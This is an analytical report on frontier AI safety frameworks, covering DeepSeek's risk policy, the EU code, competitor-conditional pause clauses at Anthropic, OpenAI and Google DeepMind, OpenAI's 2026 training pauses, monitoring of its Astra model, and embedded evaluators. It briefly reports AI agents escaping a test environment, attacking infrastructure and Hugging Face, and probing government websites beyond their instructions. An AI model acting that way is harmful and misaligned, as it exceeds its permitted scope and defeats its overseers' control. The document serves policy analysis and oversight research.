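| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Loss of human control | Deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between AI systems | Loss of control, including self-replication and self-improvement |

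DeepSeek's policy also resembles the EU code in its vocabulary. It calls these dangers "systemic risks", the AI Act's term. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy concerns risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities", and the AI Act defines systemic risk through a model's "high-impact capabilities". Both the policy and the code call for a safety margin, and both cover a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. The code covers tendencies in its rules for identifying risks, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares with companies' frameworks.

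This many shared terms are unlikely to be a coincidence, but DeepSeek may not have taken them directly from the code. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website, also uses the code's terms, so a company could adopt the language without reading any European law. xAI (2026) cites the code as the source of some terms in its framework, whereas the published accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention only the Chinese framework.

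DeepSeek probably took its list of risks from other developers or researchers rather than from a government's text. A better clue to this is that the list omits nuclear and radiological risks. The EU code and version 2.0 of the Chinese government's framework both include nuclear weapons. The Shanghai laboratory's tests and the main risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 both combined biological and chemical risks and left out nuclear ones.

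DeepSeek's policy and the EU code have converged on which risks to look for and, to some extent, on how to test for them, but much less on supervision. The accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe no duty to report to a regulator and no required outside evaluation, whereas the EU code normally calls for both.

### Access to the European market

DeepSeek could have written the policy to protect its business in Europe. The Commission gained the power to fine developers four months before the policy appeared, and the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. European demand for Chinese models is also growing. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) reports that European companies are turning to them because they are cheap, can run on a company's own hardware and would remain available if the American government cut off access to American models. Siemens, for example, has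 built Alibaba's Qwen models into one of its software products.

But no leading Chinese developer has signed the EU's general-purpose code, and none was among the roughly 190 signatories of the separate code on marking AI-generated content. One possible reason, according to 虎嗅网, is that expanding in Europe could prompt Beijing to restrict exports of frontier models' weights.

DeepSeek also releases its model weights for free. A European company that runs them on its own computers pays DeepSeek nothing, so DeepSeek has less revenue to lose in Europe than its popularity there suggests. Bradford's theory assumes that firms comply to protect their sales, and DeepSeek has less reason to do so than Google or OpenAI.

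### Chinese policy and imitation of peers

Chinese rules explain DeepSeek's ethics committee better than European ones. Since December 2023, China has required organisations doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas to set up a science and technology ethics committee with at least seven members. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and almost the same name. The Chinese rule also calls for members from outside the organisation, but DeepSeek invites outsiders only when necessary.

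DeepSeek has responded to domestic rules before. It published an explanation of how it trains its models in September 2025, when China's labelling rules took effect. The new policy also came out less than three months after version 3.0 of the government's framework, although the government could not have punished DeepSeek for ignoring the framework.

DeepSeek may also want to keep official support for open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that Chinese government support had contributed substantially to these models' success but might not last. If a company can show that it withholds its most dangerous weights, the government has less reason to restrict all open-weight releases.

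Every large Chinese developer operates under much the same government, so this explanation doesn't explain why DeepSeek published a detailed policy when Z.ai, which had promised a framework in Seoul, still had none in June 2026.

Imitation of peers could partly explain DeepSeek's framework. By 2026 all the leading American developers had frameworks, and DeepSeek's models were close enough to theirs to invite comparison. The SemiAnalysis count and the tests of DeepSeek's model had also drawn attention to its safety record that autumn. But DeepSeek did not simply copy an American document. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks mainly for hosted services, while DeepSeek's includes a separate approval for open weights, which Anthropic doesn't need.

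The most likely account combines the second and third explanations. DeepSeek probably set up its committee to fit Chinese rules and took its risk areas from the Shanghai framework. The people who wrote that framework follow European and American work closely, so European ideas could have reached DeepSeek even if the European market had little influence. That would be real convergence without a Brussels effect in Bradford's sense.

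### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The developers' later behaviour should make the motive clearer. If DeepSeek mainly wants access to Europe, it will probably start sending reports to the AI Office, hire independent evaluators and revise its policy when the code changes. Alibaba, which has customers such as Siemens, would also probably adopt a similar policy before Chinese developers that sell mostly at home.

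If the Chinese government is the main influence, developers with few foreign customers should publish similar policies at about the same time, provide for the same kind of committee, and revise their policies after the government updates its framework. If companies are imitating one another, they should borrow passages from rivals' policies and publish soon after a rival does, regardless of when legal changes occur. Policy drafts or interviews with the people who wrote them would be better evidence than any of these patterns, but companies rarely make either available.

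MiniMax launched its M4 model the same week as DeepSeek's policy. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that M4 could find serious software flaws, escape a closed test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company restricted some capabilities in the public version and said it would offer them only to a small number of Chinese research institutions that meet its conditions.

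That restriction gives European customers nothing, so MiniMax probably did not adopt it to gain access to their market. MiniMax may have followed the example of Anthropic's similar staged release of Mythos, or it may simply have been alarmed by its own test results. Both companies gave domestic organisations first access to dangerous capabilities. If that becomes normal practice, American and Chinese developers could follow the same standard for staged release while defenders in each country get different tools.

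## How companies change their safety policies when rivals or governments push

How strictly DeepSeek treats a new model depends on what other developers have already released. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their promises conditional on what rivals do. Successive versions of these three companies' safety frameworks show which promises they found hard to keep.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

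Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The original commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work falls behind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the promise to pause covered deployment as well as development.

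Anthropic said from the beginning that it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

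The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records other changes. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and dropped a numerical safety buffer. Anthropic said frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

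In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its third level of security, ASL-3, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It activated ASL-3 the same month. The company argued that the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk. That argument does not mention competitors, and it may be sound. But because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet.

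### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3 replaced the general promise to pause with a list of safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it published the new version. The first was that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended.

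Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it thought no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called defending against the top-priority operations of the most capable states "currently not possible".

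An Anthropic executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It therefore loosened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

Some of Anthropic's promises remained unconditional, including one to maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The company also took on new duties to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate roadmap for security and other safeguards. The report must explain the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The roadmap sets goals that the company describes as public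 but "not hard commitments".

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that have crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
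| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose four companies have highly capable models. Anthropic and two others have excellent safeguards, while the fourth has almost none. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it is not in the lead and one competitor is careless. It may still choose to delay, and in April 2026 it added a sentence to make clear that it might pause in other circumstances.

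The research threshold matters for the same reason, and Anthropic has revised it twice since February. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. To judge acceleration, the company looks for progress at twice the earlier rate.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress at a constant rate would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. For example, if rising costs would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools doubled it again, AI would account for half the progress, yet the model would not pass the second test. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. The narrower definition also postpones the point at which its promises to delay can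 apply.

### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The company promised not to release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 revision, it would consider releasing a model it judged high-risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, according to Fortune (2025).

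This change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 rating measured the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the new "High" and "Critical" levels describe what a model can do before safeguards. In principle, the same model with the same safeguards could be eligible for release under both versions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

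The new clause on "marginal risk" was a more substantial change. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the danger to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. It must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and may adjust its safeguards only if:

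- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim

The clause requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards if it can't establish what a rival is doing, whereas Anthropic's appendix imposes no duty to delay if Anthropic is similarly unsure about its rivals. Since companies know little about one another's security, this difference could matter more than the wording of the promises.

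Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary safety decisions. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk from other companies' models. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement, and an outsider would have trouble finding out how much that risk influenced the advisers.

### Google DeepMind and the spread of the exception

In May 2024, Google DeepMind said in its first Frontier Safety Framework that it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025, it described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would benefit society much less unless every developer of such models adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

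Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and set thresholds for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). METR found that this version still contained conditions for halting development and deployment. The framework now covered more dangers, but the company was less clearly obliged to act on them.

| Date | Company | How rivals' conduct could affect its promises |
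|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lower safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption of its measures might depend on others adopting similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adjusted safeguards after a rival's release, under three conditions |
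| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promises to delay only in particular competitive situations |

Within about six months, all three companies had written down some version of the same exception. They may have copied one another or noticed the same problem independently. They agreed on this exception much sooner than on thresholds or how to test for them.

### How a clause about rivals can lower every standard

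An invented example shows how such clauses could weaken safeguards even if nobody wants that to happen. Two companies each block 90% of dangerous requests. Each may lower its standard if the other's is weaker, as long as it stays 5 percentage points ahead. Neither can see all of the other's safeguards, so each underestimates the share of requests its rival blocks by 10 points.

| Step | Company that acts | Its estimate of the rival | Its new standard |
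|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | B | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | A | 70% | 75% |
| 4 | B | 65% | 70% |

A and B both begin by blocking 90% of dangerous requests. After four steps, A blocks 75% and B blocks 70%. At every step, the company that acts believes it is the more careful of the two, and neither set out to weaken the industry's standard.

OpenAI's conditions would make this less likely, because it has to confirm the rival's weakness and a public announcement would give the rival a chance to correct a mistake. This protection is weakest for the security of model weights, which outsiders can hardly see.

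Standards can also fall even when no company makes a mistake. If a third company really does block only 60%, both of the others may lower their standards to 65%. Each might reasonably conclude that its own change adds little risk, because the third company's model is already available. But attackers would then have three poorly protected models to choose from, any of which might be better suited to a particular attack or easier to get.

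These clauses could still cause a race to lower safety standards, but they are not evidence that one has begun. OpenAI has promised to announce any such adjustment, and its statements about its most dangerous model so far describe stricter safeguards.

### Whether one company's restraint achieves anything

Anthropic defends its approach by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. In its view, if a careful company stops, careless ones will continue and set the pace. The careful company would also lose the advanced models it needs for safety research, and with them some of its influence on policy, so the world could end up less safe. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

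Barclays gave a similar reason for leaving the banks' climate alliance after its rivals had left. Every company in an industry can make this argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and recommends that third parties judge all frontier developers' safety arguments, and that countries harmonise their rules "to avoid a race to the bottom".

The defence is fairly strong for misuse, because a terrorist refused by one model can use another that is just as capable. It is much weaker for accidents. For example, OpenAI could have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face by restraining them, whatever Google or DeepSeek did.

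The defence also depends on how close the rivals are. A company that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still be ahead, which is presumably why Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead. Several developers are at about the same level, so that promise may never apply.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its own work without waiting for its rivals. The company reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that staff had been trying out a model for very long tasks when it failed in ways the usual tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

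The Hugging Face attack led to a much larger interruption. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

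A second reason for caution was Astra, a new model that OpenAI thought might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks under its framework. The framework requires extra safeguards during the development of such a model. OpenAI required stronger isolation for risky work and began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, so the threshold seems to have worked roughly as intended. If the monitoring system raises an alarm about a critical boundary, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

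OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. It also reports that these measures delayed its research and that a significant number of workloads were still paused in mid-August. This is the company's own account, but OpenAI has little obvious reason to falsely tell investors and rivals that it has slowed down.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had written in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. In September it was still citing that version, so it had apparently strengthened its practice before its written policy.

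OpenAI then paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, after agents went beyond their instructions on American government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news agency report in Teknisk Ukeblad, adds that the company would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses.

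The pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly and remain a leading developer, but they are weaker evidence that one would stop for long. Each followed an incident or failure that OpenAI had to fix anyway, and politicians were already pressing developers to slow down. A two-week pause also sets a developer back far less than the open-ended one that Anthropic promised in 2023.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

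Outside scrutiny of unreleased models also increased during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, although Anthropic's policy did not yet require an outside review. METR then updated its review because it expected the public version of the report to change, which suggests that the review influenced what Anthropic told the public.

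In September the leaders of several frontier developers called for slower development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company, as the intended first step. Anthropic promised to give these evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then made the same promise on 12 September.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received employee-like access, and the company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

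A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The practice had spread quickly, but in a weaker form. Transluce, a nonprofit, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Its pilot lasts six weeks and covers a few models, and Transluce may not publish results about any that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refuses. The unredacted findings go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

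Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes further terms, which bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

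Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

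Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI had presented it as fulfilling the White House commitment of September, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The White House commitment required only assessment by outside evaluators, which is easier to provide than an employee's access. OpenAI was probably imitating Anthropic when it made the stronger promise, but the government-backed commitment gave it a less demanding standard to meet.

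### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on military use

Governments can also push a company to drop a restriction. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems.

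Courts have disagreed about the two designations, which rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

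The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is a problem for developers, because they use the same control to add filters and withdraw dangerous models. The government had relied on that control in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable and Mythos.

The dispute concerns how a customer may use a model, which Anthropic regulates separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is still useful evidence because the company kept its restrictions and accepted the consequences. Other developers will have noticed, and one that wants military contracts now has a reason not to adopt such limits at all. Outsiders would never see that decision.

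### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic also faced criticism for promising too little. On 18 November 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to the center's newsletter.

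The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. People with such different views are very unlikely to have all wanted Anthropic to pause, and some may have objected mainly to the contrast between its warnings and its conduct.

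The accusation about self-improvement has some factual basis. NPR mentions a recent outside report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development significantly, which had raised concern among researchers. The public knew about this partly because outsiders could examine the company. Anthropic had already cited its rivals to defend ending its promise to pause, and critics who reject that argument will not find the other changes reassuring.

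Anthropic nonetheless received the highest grade of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. The version of xAI's framework that METR examined contained no condition for halting development, so xAI had no such promise to abandon. If critics punish companies more for breaking a promise than for never making one, companies may decide to promise less from the start.

### Less promised, more disclosed

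The changes to the frameworks amount to a limited race to the bottom in promises to stop. Anthropic weakened the clearest of these promises, citing competition as one reason. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already allowed similar exceptions. The companies' policies on stopping became looser and more alike, a combination that Vogel and Kagan's work on regulation treats as possible.

The evidence about conduct is more favourable. OpenAI tightened its controls and delayed its own research, at least for a time, and both companies let outsiders see more of their work than they had a year earlier. Serious incidents may have put more pressure on the companies that summer than competition did. It is uncertain whether the stricter practices will last once the incidents are less fresh, particularly as OpenAI has not written all of these practices into its framework.

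Companies have disclosed more as they have weakened their promises to stop, and Anthropic made both changes in the same document. California requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them another reason to prefer reports to firm promises. Reports can still restrain a company if customers, employees or governments act on them.

Anthropic's policy allows the company to report that AI developers together are imposing a high level of risk and still proceed, on the ground that its own models add relatively little. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, would have to approve that report. Anthropic would have to explain what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.
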